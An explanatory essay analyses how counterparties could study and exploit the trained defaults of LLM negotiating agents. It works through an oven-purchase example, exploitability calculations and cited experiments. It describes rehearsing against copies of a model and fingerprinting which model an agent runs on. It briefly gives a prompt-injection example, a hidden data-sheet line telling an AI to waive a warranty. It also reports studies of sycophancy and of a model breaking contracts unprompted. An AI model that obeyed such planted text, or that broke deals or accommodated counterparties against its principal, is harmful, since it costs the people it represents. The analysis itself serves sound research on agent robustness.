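# How counterparties can exploit the predictable defaults of AI negotiating agents

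## What does an AI negotiating agent do when its instructions run out?

An AI negotiating agent is software that bargains on behalf of a person or firm, called the principal. Most current agents run on large language models, which are programs that learn to read and write ordinary language from very large bodies of text. They can therefore negotiate any term that words can express, not only price. The agent is called the delegate, and the other party to the deal, human or machine, is the counterparty. The principal gives the delegate a mandate, which consists of instructions about what to seek and authority to commit the principal within certain limits.

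No set of instructions covers everything that can come up in a negotiation. When a point isn't covered, the agent still has to act, and what it does depends largely on how a developer trained the underlying model. Many principals may use the same model, so a counterparty who has learned its defaults may be able to structure a deal so that the agent settles the open points in the counterparty's favor.

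Suppose a bakery owner tells her delegate to buy a particular model of oven for no more than $20,000, with delivery by 1 March. If she would rather keep her old oven than pay more, $20,000 is her reservation price, the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to no deal. The delegate negotiates with a dealer who would refuse anything below $16,000, so any price between $16,000 and $20,000 leaves both sides better off than walking away. Negotiators call that range the zone of possible agreement. The owner did not say who pays if the oven breaks down in its first year.

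The omission can hurt the principal even when the delegate respects both limits. Suppose one oven in ten breaks down in the first year and a repair costs $3,000. The expected repair bill is $300, so an owner who would pay up to $20,000 for an oven with repairs included should pay at most $19,700 for one without. If the delegate agrees to $19,900 and leaves repairs to the bakery, it stays under the cap but leaves its principal worse off than with no deal.

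*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) asks, as lawyers do, who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its authority, but the bakery's delegate stayed within its authority. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) judges negotiating agents by five legal duties of human agents: loyalty, obedience to actual authority, confidentiality, candor and diligence. If the delegate failed its owner, the failure was closer to a lack of diligence than to disobedience.

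### The gap in the mandate and the gap in the contract

The owner's mandate doesn't say who pays for repairs, so the delegate has to deal with the question during the talks. It can pause and ask her. It can propose that the dealer pay for first-year repairs, or accept a clause under which the bakery pays. It can also never raise the matter, which leaves the question open in the deal as well and is easy to overlook afterwards. *Drift-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with faulty instructions, describes the choice between acting and asking as one that an agent faces at every step. Most benchmarks don't test this choice, because they are designed as if users' instructions were never ambiguous.

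The signed contract covers repairs if the talks produce a repair clause, whatever its content. Otherwise the contract has a gap of its own, which nobody needs to fill until an oven fails in, say, September. The owner and the dealer may then settle the matter by phone, or their agents may settle it, or a judge may as a last resort.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that negotiating agents leave contingencies out of contracts unless prompted to address them. Three models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) negotiated an eleven-week catering contract, in some versions with ingredient prices, spoilage and delivery losses that varied at random. The agents could write contingency clauses, which say what happens if a stated event occurs, such as a deduction from the next payment after a short delivery.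 Their prompts told them only to maximize their utility. Of 162 negotiations, 159 ended in agreement, and none of the agreed contracts contained a contingency clause. Adding a line to the prompt was enough to produce such clauses, so the models were able to write them. However, the added clauses did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to fulfill. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agents tend to omit these clauses than that the omission does harm.

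How a court would treat the bakery's contract depends partly on why it doesn't mention repairs. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) distinguishes three explanations for a missing term. The parties may have known they disagreed and preferred not to argue about it before signing. They may have shared an understanding that wasn't worth writing down. Or neither may have thought of it. American courts can supply a term that is "reasonable in the circumstances", and for goods the Uniform Commercial Code adds an implied warranty that they are fit for ordinary use. The omission may therefore help the bakery if the breakdown comes from a defect the warranty covers, and a dealer who knows the law will want a clause that excludes the warranty. Arbel and Hoffman also point out that some omissions are efficient drafting rather than gaps, because the parties know which term the law will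 supply.

All of this assumes people who had, or could have had, a view about repairs. To test how much of the parties' thinking a reader can recover from the rest of a contract, Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated term in real agreements and asked readers to predict it. Practicing lawyers recovered 59% of the hidden terms and language models 88%. But Arbel and Hoffman limit the result to contracts that people wrote. A contract between two AI agents need not reflect any human's view of the missing term, and they tentatively suggest that courts may have to look for intent in the principals' instructions instead. In the oven case, those instructions gave only a price and a date, so a judge would find nothing in them about repairs.

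### Why mandates are never complete

Even if the owner had added a line on repairs to her mandate, it would have left out other matters, such as installation, the removal of the old oven, or what happens to her deposit if the dealer goes bankrupt before March.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why the list does not end. In economics, a complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that specifies what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly with the principal, but in practice nobody can write one. People do not foresee everything, and past some point further thinking and drafting are not worth the effort. Courts cannot verify some things that matter. People also leave contracts open on purpose because they expect to know more later and to renegotiate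 then. A party may also keep quiet about a contingency because raising it would reveal private information, such as a dealer's knowledge that this oven's thermostat tends to fail.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared contracts with reward functions, the rules by which developers score an AI system's behavior in training. Like people who draft contracts, reward designers cannot think of every situation. Coding for each one also costs too much, and nobody yet knows how to turn some goals into a score. They conclude that a reward function is routinely and unavoidably wrong somewhere. The argument also applies to the bakery's mandate, although that is only a few lines of text that the owner hands to a finished model. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) likewise argues that anticipating all possible scenarios in the task instructions users give to such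 agents would cost too much. The agent thus works under two incomplete specifications, the owner's mandate and the developer's training. Where the mandate doesn't cover a situation, the agent falls back on training that the developer did not design with this bakery in mind.

Longer instructions help less than one might hope. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI financial adviser that is told to maximize a client's expected wealth at retirement and pursues an extremely risky strategy. The designers then tell it to maximize the probability of reaching a comfortable minimum, and it builds up wealth on paper that the client cannot turn into cash. Anyone who has drafted instructions for a contractor will recognize how each correction closes one gap but leaves another that nobody notices until it matters.

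The owner could instead require the delegate to consult her about everything, but if she has to approve every clause, she might as well negotiate herself. In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the cost of acting through someone else into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on assurances of good conduct, and a residual loss from decisions that still differ from what the principal would have chosen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies these categories to AI agents, explaining that wider freedom to act saves the principal review time but raises the residual loss.

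### How training could produce a habit

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a worker whose contract pays her for carrying boxes across a room. She walks around a vase in her path, although the contract does not mention vases. She treats this as an implied term because she knows that breaking things brings blame, a bill or a bad reputation. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes will ignore the vase. A language model falls somewhere between the two. It has learned about what people consider reasonable from a great deal of text, and further training has made it favor some ways of responding over others.

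Much of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, treat it as an incomplete contract between developer and model. The developer starts from a model that already writes fluently and trains it on examples of good answers. For a given prompt *x* the model then writes two answers, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and a human rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that

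P(rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) / [exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *r*(*x*, *y*₂)],

so that equal scores mean a coin flip and a lead of one point means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Finally the developer adjusts the language model until it produces high-scoring answers more often.

The raters judge a finite set of cases, but what the model learns from them also shapes its behavior in situations no rater considered. For example, Stanczak and colleagues note that if longer answers tend to earn higher scores for helpfulness, the model may become long-winded without any user asking for it, whether or not the length helps anyone.

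Extending this to bargaining is a hypothesis. In most training conversations, the model talks to the person it should help, and raters probably favor answers that go along with that person's wishes, stay friendly and finish the task. In a negotiation, the model talks mainly to the counterparty. If it still accommodates whoever it is talking to, an agent whose instructions don't cover repairs will tend to accept the dealer's repair clause or let the subject drop, since either makes it easier to close the deal.

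Research in a related setting supports part of this chain. Arbel and Hoffman cite work from 2023 by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in five leading assistants and traced it to training on human feedback. But a model that is sycophantic toward its user may not be soft on the user's opponent. It could equally learn that helping means fighting hard for whoever wrote the mandate. The catering experiment gives some reason to doubt that models are accommodating toward counterparties. When Sajja and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol perform contracts as the customer, it broke them without provocation in 90% of games against a cooperative supplier, typically by withholding the final payment once the goods had arrived. The missing contingency clauses fit the hypothesis, but a failure to think ahead would also explain them.

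Whatever the habit, it will probably last, because training fixes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Every principal who uses that version of the model gets the same parameters. Another provider's model may have different habits.

A hired buyer would fill the gap differently because human agents, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe, have their own utility functions. One broker earns a commission and wants to close the sale by Friday; another hopes the bakery will hire her again and pushes for repair cover. Such interests can pull a broker away from what the owner wants, but they vary from person to person, so a dealer has to learn how each broker behaves. An AI agent earns no commission, and *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) accordingly models AI agents as uninfluenced by payment and without a stake in what their users finally do. The absence of such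 interests removes a familiar source of disloyalty, but also much of the variation between agents.

### What counts as a trained default

A trained default is what a delegate tends to do, because of its training, when its principal's instructions leave a gap. It is only a tendency because language models produce their output partly at random. Arbel and Hoffman cite a 2024 study by Berk Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% across repeated runs of identical prompts, even under settings that should have removed the randomness. A delegate that accepts the dealer's repair clause in 80 negotiations out of 100 has a default, though nobody can be sure what it will do in the next one.

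Two bakery owners might give the same model the same mandate, with neither mentioning repairs. One has a mechanic in the family, and the other dreads repair bills. Their agents can't tell the owners apart, so both will show the same tendency from training, and it will suit one owner better than the other.

A delegate might also accept the dealer's repair clause for reasons other than a default. If the owner had written that the bakery would handle its own repairs, the delegate would be following an instruction, and deleting that line might change its behavior. It might also make a random error, such as misreading $3,000 as $300 on one occasion, but the dealer can't count on that the way it can count on a default, which tends to go the same way from one deal to the next. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants a command in material the delegate reads, such as a hidden line in the oven's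 data sheet that tells any AI system to waive the warranty, and the delegate follows an instruction from the wrong person. To exploit a default, a dealer needs only an ordinary offer with an unfavorable repair clause or no repair clause at all.

The wording of an agent's instructions can influence its behavior beyond what they explicitly say, so instructions and defaults are hard to separate in practice. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports on an experimental marketplace in which people wrote instructions for buying and selling agents. Outcomes varied at least as much as when humans negotiated with each other, and the differences tracked who wrote the instructions. The writers' gender and personality helped to explain the results even though the agents had no access to those characteristics. If a curt owner and a chatty one both forget to mention repairs, their agents may therefore handle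 repairs differently. Some of the variation may come from matters that the instructions did cover, such as how hard to push on price, so agents could still share a default on everything else. But the finding is evidence against the idea that all agents running on a given model bargain alike regardless of who wrote their instructions.

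## Why is it worth money to predict what the agent will do?

If a dealer knows how the bakery's delegate would handle a breakdown that the contract doesn't cover, the dealer can use that knowledge before signing to decide whether to bring up repairs at all. The knowledge is worth money if the dealer would otherwise have missed a chance to profit from the delegate's habit.

Game theorists measure such openings by exploitability, which is how much an opponent gains by choosing its best reply to a known way of playing. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every round to an opponent who has noticed. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the exact definition for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Write *b*₂(σ₁) for the most that player 2 can earn against a player 1 who follows strategy σ₁. Write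 *v*₂* for what player 2 earns in equilibrium, when neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The exploitability of σ₁ is then

ε₁(σ₁) = *b*₂(σ₁) − *v*₂*.

If a win scores 1 point and a loss scores −1, the equilibrium value of rock-paper-scissors is zero. Against a player who always plays rock, the best reply is paper, which scores 1 point a round. That is 1 point more than the equilibrium value, so always playing rock has an exploitability of 1.

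An opponent who hasn't noticed the habit gets none of this, except by luck. The value of a prediction is the counterparty's expected payoff when it knows the default, minus its expected payoff when it doesn't. Let *a* be the counterparty's action, *d* the delegate's default, *u*(*a*, *d*) the counterparty's payoff, and E an average over the defaults that the counterparty thinks possible. Then

*V* = E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *d*)] − max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *d*)].

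In the first term, the counterparty learns the default before picking its action. In the second, it must pick one action to use against every default the delegate might have. As long as the delegate doesn't react to being studied, *V* can't be negative, because the counterparty can ignore what it learns. *V* is zero when the same action is best for every default.

### The oven case in numbers

Suppose the bakery is now buying a less reliable oven. One in four breaks down in the first year, and a repair costs $4,000. If the dealer brings up repairs, the delegate gets a clause requiring the dealer to pay for all repairs, at an expected cost to the dealer of 0.25 × $4,000 = $1,000.

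If the dealer leaves repairs out, its cost depends on how the delegate settles the repair bill after a breakdown. One kind of delegate splits the bill, so the dealer pays $2,000. Another kind insists that the dealer pay the full $4,000 plus a $2,400 penalty, perhaps for the bread the bakery couldn't bake. Lawyers call a gap-filling rule a penalty default when it is deliberately unfavorable to the party who could have raised the missing term. The dealer's costs, averaged over ovens that break and ovens that don't, are as follows.

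| | Delegate splits | Delegate insists |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer raises repairs | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Dealer leaves repairs out | $500 | $1,600 |

The dealer therefore gains $500 by not mentioning repairs if the delegate splits, and loses $600 if the delegate insists. Suppose half of all bakeries use a model that splits, half use one that insists, and the dealer can't tell them apart. Not mentioning repairs would then cost the dealer $1,050 on average, $50 more than raising them, so it raises them with every bakery.

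Now suppose the dealer can tell the two models apart. When it faces the model that splits, it leaves repairs out and saves $500. When it faces the other model, it raises repairs as before and saves nothing. The prediction is therefore worth an average of $250 per deal. All of that money comes from the bakeries whose delegates split, each of which is $500 worse off in expectation than when the dealer was guessing. The bakeries whose delegates insist are unaffected.

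We can calculate the exploitability of each habit from the same numbers. In one equilibrium, the dealer raises repairs, and the delegate would insist if the dealer didn't. Relative to that equilibrium, the exploitability is $500 for splitting and zero for insisting.

In this case, a prediction is worth money to the dealer only because of the penalty. Without the penalty, a delegate that insists would cost the silent dealer $1,000, the same as if the dealer had raised repairs. Silence could then never hurt the dealer, so it would leave repairs out of every contract without knowing anything about anyone's delegate. It would still save $250 on average, and the bakeries whose delegates split would still lose $500 each. The bakeries would lose because their delegates are soft, and making the delegates harder to predict would not help if they stayed equally soft on average.

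### What the calculation takes for granted

These illustrative figures hold the price of the oven fixed, but a delegate that noticed the missing clause could ask for a discount. Suppose it takes $500 off the price whenever the contract doesn't cover repairs. If the delegate would later split the repair bill, the discount cancels the $500 the dealer saves on repairs. If it would later insist, leaving repairs out now loses the dealer $1,100. The dealer can't profit from the omission with either delegate, so knowing the default is worth nothing to it. A discount of only $200 would leave the dealer $300 of the gain.

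But to set the right discount, the delegate has to notice that repairs are missing and predict its own later behavior. A delegate that could do both could have raised repairs in the negotiation. In the catering experiment, no agent wrote a contingency clause without prompting, which gives little reason to expect such foresight by default.

Competition among dealers might produce the discount without any effort from the delegate. If several dealers know that a certain model splits repair bills, each can afford to undercut the others by up to $500, and the bakery recovers in the price what it loses on repairs. This is probably the best reason to think that the simple calculation overstates the harm from predictable defaults. It doesn't apply when the bakery has already settled on one dealer, or when only one dealer knows about the habit.

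The calculation also assumes that someone will carry out the default. An oven may fail ten months after the sale, and by then the provider may have replaced the model, or the owner may take the dealer's call herself and be less accommodating than her delegate. If whoever steps in would insist on the full bill and the penalty, the dealer would lose $600 instead of gaining $500, so it should leave repairs out only if it is more than 6/11 (about 55%) sure that the delegate will be there to split the bill. Likewise, if a delegate demands $2,400 but never collects it, its threat to insist will stop deterring dealers once they find out.

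### Using a prediction is harder than having one

A counterparty must also be able to use what it knows to make a better move, and some AI negotiators appear to be bad at this. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen3-235B play both buyer and seller of a car. The two sides had ten terms to settle, including price, delivery, warranty and color. In some conditions, the prompt gave one side a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Each side scored from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal contract.

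When only the seller had the list, the seller's average result fell by 0.044 compared with negotiations in which neither side had it, and the buyer's rose by 0.069. When only the buyer had the list, the buyer's average result rose by 0.016. Each condition had 100 negotiations. Judging by the reported standard errors, the seller's loss and the informed buyer's gain could both be chance. The uninformed buyer's gain is too large to dismiss that way, so giving the seller the list did have an effect, but it helped the buyer.

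The models had processed the list, and their written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers then moved their offers toward what the buyer wanted without getting much in return. In a second experiment, Cosentino and colleagues required both agents to write down what they would give and what they wanted for it before each offer, but the agreements became no more efficient.

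It is debatable how far this applies to defaults. The models received information about preferences rather than habits, and they had to apply it across ten terms and many turns. Leaving out one clause is far simpler, and a human dealer or a few lines of ordinary software could do it. The experiment gives reason to doubt that an AI counterparty would find such a strategy unaided, but much less reason to doubt that a person who had found it could use it.

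A negotiating agent can also lose heavily to opponents who predict nothing. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) estimates exploitability with a fixed pool of adversarial strategies, because computing the best possible reply to an agent is rarely practical. The score is how much more the adversaries earn against the model, on average, than a fair split would give them. In a four-round negotiation over several items, with each side's valuations private, a small Gemma 4 model scored 0.06. After fine-tuning on examples of rule-based expert play, it scored 6.03, because it had learned to concede on every item. Further training that penalized exploitable play lowered the score to 0.14.

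Meanwhile, the fine-tuned model's average payoff against cooperative partners had risen from 6.04 to 7.05, so a developer who tested it only with such partners would have called the fine-tuning a success. Arumugam and colleagues write that this kind of fine-tuning consistently weakens resistance to exploitation, but their results are more mixed, since the same model became harder to exploit in auctions and in a simplified form of poker. The scores also depend on which adversaries are in the pool, and even when a score is near zero, some other strategy might exploit the model more. Like the dealer who leaves repairs out of every contract because nothing bad can come of it, the adversaries followed set strategies and did not study the model beforehand. Their winnings therefore reflect how readily the model gives way, rather than any prediction of what it would do.

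### When it pays to be predictable

The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument that a principal can benefit from a delegate whose behavior others can predict. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer for whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $18,000 he would gain $2,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

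A delegate with a fixed limit can serve the same purpose as the bet. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorizes an agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board can't meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, the buyer wins. The bakery is in a similar position, with a dealer who would accept anything from $16,000 and an owner who would pay up to $20,000. If the dealer knows that the delegate can't go above $16,100, the dealer would still rather make $100 on the sale than lose it. The owner then keeps $3,900 of the $4,000 at stake because the dealer can predict what her delegate will do.

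This works only if the dealer sees the limit. Otherwise, as Schelling notes, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The limit also has to be hard to undo. In the house example, the seller might offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. With an AI delegate, the dealer might telephone the owner, who would rather pay $18,000 than go without an oven. And if both sides commit to incompatible prices, there is no sale.

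Argument can undo a commitment too. Schelling observed that a negotiator may free an opponent from a commitment by showing that it doesn't apply, or that the opponent has misread it. A language model seems especially open to this, since it bargains by reading and answering arguments. If a dealer can persuade the delegate that delivery is separate from the price, the $16,100 limit offers little protection. A principle, such as "the dealer pays for first-year repairs", may be easier to hold to than a number, and Schelling thought that convincing commitments usually rest on a principle.

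People keep commitments partly because they lose something by breaking them. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models this formally, with the ability to commit coming from what a bargainer would lose by conceding. A language model loses nothing by conceding, so a dealer who believes that a delegate will hold firm needs some other basis for that belief, such as a limit that the delegate's software enforces or long experience of how the model behaves.

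The best-known general result on visible delegates, which is broader than Schelling's examples, comes from *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991). It covers games in which each player sends a delegate and everyone knows the delegates' contracts. In these games, any Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one player without hurting another, can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. Roughly, it becomes the only outcome from which no one would want to depart at any stage. The paper's example is a market with two firms that choose how much to produce. Acting alone, such firms usually produce more than would maximize their joint profit, but delegates with known contracts can prevent this.

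The theorem supports predictability only up to a point. Some Pareto optimal outcomes give nearly everything to one side, so the theorem doesn't imply that a principal with a predictable delegate does well. It implies that much depends on the contract's terms. In Fershtman and colleagues' game the principals write those terms, but the bakery owner didn't write her delegate's default and may not know what it is.

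Predictability therefore harms the principal when the counterparty's best reply to a known default leaves her worse off than if the counterparty hadn't known about it. Splitting disputed bills does this, because the best reply is to leave more bills open to dispute. So does conceding a little after each refusal, because it rewards another refusal. A known default of insisting on full repairs does no harm, because the dealer's best reply is to put repairs in the contract. A firm price limit helps the principal if the other side can accept it, but loses her the deal if it can't. Even a generous default can be safe if it is conditional. If a delegate reliably splits bills, but only with dealers who raised the subject before signing, dealers have no reason to keep quiet about it.

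### One model, many principals

Working out a delegate's default is worth the cost if the dealer can use it in enough deals. Suppose the dealer spends $5,000 in staff time and spoiled negotiations to learn how the two models behave and how to tell them apart. At $250 a deal, it recovers that cost after 20 sales, and 1,000 sales bring in $250,000. Studying human buyers one at a time would seldom be worth the cost, because few bakeries buy enough ovens. A widely used model can be worth studying even if it negotiates as well as those buyers, because the dealer can spread the cost over sales to all of its users.

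A fixed opponent is also easier to study than one that adapts. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) points out that once one player's strategy is fixed, finding the best reply is a single-learner problem to which standard reinforcement learning methods apply. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses this approach on Solly, an AI player of liar's poker, by training opponents against frozen versions of it. A compact neural network was enough for these opponents because Solly's strategy didn't change while they learned. A language model is also fixed between updates, although its prompt changes from one principal to the next.

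In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn about the risk of many organizations depending on the same few models, and say that firms on both sides of a deal will probably draw on the same commercial providers. They also describe how an agent could find a flaw in its counterparty's agent and build a strategy around it, which they consider most feasible when the exploiting agent is more capable. They report no case of this happening.

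Reid and colleagues add that a firm usually can't see which model the other side uses, which partly protects principals. Suppose the dealer has to guess the model from the delegate's writing style and is right 80% of the time. When it guesses that it faces the model that splits, it leaves repairs out and gains an average of 0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $600 = $280. That happens in half of its deals, so the guess is worth $140 per deal instead of $250. If the dealer is right only about 55% of the time or less, the guess is worth nothing. Variation in how principals write their instructions also makes the prediction less accurate.

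But the protection weakens if one model dominates the market. If nine bakeries in ten use the model that splits, the dealer can leave repairs out of every contract without identifying which bakeries use it. The dealer gains an average of 0.9 × $500 − 0.1 × $600 = $390 per deal, and recognizing the exceptions would add only $60. The bakeries lose more than ever, even though predicting each one's behavior now adds little, because the dealer needs to know only which model is popular and what that model does.

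All of this requires a model's habits to carry over from one negotiation to another. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found partial evidence that they do. It compared how four small OpenAI models, since superseded, bargained across different scenarios and amounts of information. GPT-4.1-mini rarely adapted to the scenario, GPT-4o-mini consistently favored the buyer, and GPT-4.1-nano favored the seller. A counterparty could have learned those tendencies once and exploited them in later negotiations. The fourth model, o4-mini, was extremely sensitive to context, so what a dealer learned about it while selling ovens might not have applied to selling refrigerators.

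What a counterparty learns about one model might even apply to others. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Those were test questions, and models may not agree as often in a negotiation over who pays for an oven. If they do share bargaining habits, however, switching to another provider will protect a bakery less than it expects.

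Wide use could also make a tough default more valuable. Schelling argued that a union facing many employers can stake its reputation more convincingly than an employer that faces only one union, because conceding to one employer would weaken the union's position with the rest. A provider whose model bargains for thousands of bakeries has a similar reason to keep it firm on repairs, and a dealer that has met the model a hundred times already knows it will insist. No single bakery buys enough ovens to build that reputation for itself. But if the dealer has learned that a model will split repair bills, it will treat an owner who uses that model as willing to split them, even if she would never have done so herself.

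## How cheaply can a counterparty learn an agent's defaults?

The $5,000 the dealer spent studying its customers' agents was an invented figure. The real cost depends on what the dealer has to find out. The dealer can use another copy of the model to study how a delegate tends to settle a repair bill that the contract doesn't mention, months before the bakery gets in touch, because that tendency is a property of the model. The owner's $20,000 limit is part of her mandate and isn't in other copies of the model, so the dealer has to get it from her delegate during the negotiation or infer it from what the delegate does.

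An oven dealer can rehearse with a copy of a bakery's AI agent before negotiating with the live one. Rehearsing costs money, but no customer sees it, and the dealer can restart from the same point as often as it likes. Questioning the live agent costs almost nothing per question, but the agent can see the whole conversation, and the bakery can buy from another dealer if it tires of the questions.

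The idea of bargaining merely to gather information is older than language model agents. Buron, Ductor and Guessoum (2018), in *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining*, describe "curious" agents that negotiate in order to learn about an opponent for later use. In their model, a curious buyer that breaks off the talks after *k* proposals still earns

π × [logₙ(*n* + *k*) − 1],

where π is the highest price it was willing to pay at the start and *n* is a constant. This is zero before any proposals and rises with each one, so the buyer profits from talks it never meant to conclude. Buron and colleagues feared that ordinary bargainers would stop taking part. With a widely used language model, a dealer needs fewer of these sham negotiations, because it can rent a copy and negotiate with that.

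### Rehearsing on a copy

To rehearse, the dealer buys ordinary access to the model, writes the kind of mandate a bakery owner might write, and negotiates a sale that leaves out repairs. The dealer then tells the model that the oven has failed and sees how it handles the repair bill. One run is weak evidence because the model's output is partly random.

In the earlier example, leaving repairs out paid only if the delegate was more than about 55% likely to split the bill. If the delegate actually splits in 80% of cases, 30 runs will usually be enough to show that the rate is above 55%, since the standard error is about 7 percentage points and the margin is 25. If it splits in 60% of cases, the dealer needs more than 300 runs to be reasonably sure, and leaving repairs out would gain the dealer only $60 a deal, so a habit that weak is hardly worth confirming.

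Runs like these are cheap. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models haggle over groceries, with 320 negotiations per model. They estimate that the four commercial models and an AI judge that rated the conversations cost roughly $1,000 in total at list prices. That is under 80 cents a negotiation, so 300 rehearsals would cost about $235. An oven sale with a breakdown in it would take longer than six rounds over a bag of rice, and the estimate excludes the researchers' time. But even at ten times the price, 300 rehearsals with one model would cost less than half of the $5,000.

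### Do models have habits worth studying?

Rehearsals help only if the model behaves in the sale as it did in rehearsal. The broadest evidence comes from games rather than negotiations. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 standard games, making 826,990 decisions in total. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Cooperation rates in this game ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size or reasoning ability. The models differed much less in games that test coordination or strategic reasoning.

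Some of the habits were specific enough for a counterparty to plan around. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its opponent had defected (22%) than after its opponent had cooperated (14%), which rewards opponents for defecting.

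Affonso has published the profiles, so a dealer could look them up without running anything, but it couldn't learn from them who pays for repairs. A model's cooperation rate didn't even predict how large a share it demanded in bargaining games. The frontier models also played only one trial against each fixed strategy in each game, and Affonso did not run at scale the planned tests with different cover stories and goals.

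*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to an actual sale. Its test, TERMS-Bench, put each of 13 language models through 1,800 price negotiations against a simulated counterpart whose behavior the researchers controlled. The models had distinct bargaining styles. Some opened with a demanding price and held to it, some opened the same way and then made concessions, and others accepted quickly. The counterpart came in six varieties, from candid to adversarial, and each model kept the same style against all six.

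This is more useful to the dealer than a cooperation score, because it suggests that a model will treat a rehearsing dealer much as it treats a real one. The models' ranking also stayed largely the same when Zhang and colleagues replaced the artificial prices with price histories of products on Amazon. Across the 11 models tested on both versions, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. But all the models worked from the same prompt, with the setting that controls randomness at its minimum, so the study doesn't show whether the styles, which held up against different opponents, would also hold up under different principals.

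### Recognizing the model

Rehearsing doesn't help if the dealer has studied the wrong model, and knowing which company developed the agent's model may not be enough to pick the right one. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, play five games against each other. One was Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves, and both do worst if both dare. The mid-sized version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the smaller and larger versions never did.

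With a contrast that sharp, one round would usually be enough to tell which version was playing. Other differences took much longer to establish. Mammadli and colleagues measured how many runs a comparison of two models needed to match the direction of the 300-run result in 95% of cases. It needed 20 in a game about two competing firms, but 200 in Colonel Blotto, in which players spread a budget over several battlefields. Nearly all the models spread it evenly, so their play differed little.

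In an oven sale, the dealer needs a harmless question that the models tend to answer differently. Suppose the model that splits repair bills also agrees to pay for removing the old oven in 80% of negotiations, and the model that insists agrees in only 20%. By asking about removal, the dealer can then identify the model correctly 80% of the time. If the dealer finds two more minor questions that distinguish the models equally well, and the answers are independent, the majority of the three answers is right about 90% of the time. In the earlier example, a guess was worth $140 a deal at 80% accuracy and would be worth about $193 at 90%, so the two extra questions add roughly $50 a deal.

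An agent's wording might also reveal which model it runs on. Affonso compared 41,520 passages in which models explained their choices in the games, to see whether models from the same developer wrote alike. On a scale where 0 means no separation between developers and 1 means complete separation, the overall score was 0.001. Anthropic's models were an exception and averaged 0.48. This is weak evidence either way about whether the dealer could identify a model from its wording, because Affonso grouped models by developer rather than identifying each one, and a dealer normally sees an agent's messages but not its reasoning.

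Mammadli and colleagues also roughly measured the value of recognizing a model. They had a program choose which of the ten models to send into each game. One version knew which model it would face, and another had to learn from its results over 300 rounds. In Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by trusting each other, the average payoff on a scale from 0 to 100 was 88.1 with that knowledge and 78.0 without it. In the other four games, the gap was less than 4 points. Both versions also took running costs into account, so neither aimed only to maximize the payoff. A dealer selling one oven doesn't get 300 rounds to learn, so recognizing the model at the outset may matter more in a sale than it did in these games.

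### Questioning the live agent

A dealer who plans to profit from a contract that doesn't mention breakdowns has to learn the delegate's defaults before the negotiation. Asking the live delegate how it would handle a breakdown would raise the subject the dealer wants to leave out, and the delegate might respond by asking for a repair clause.

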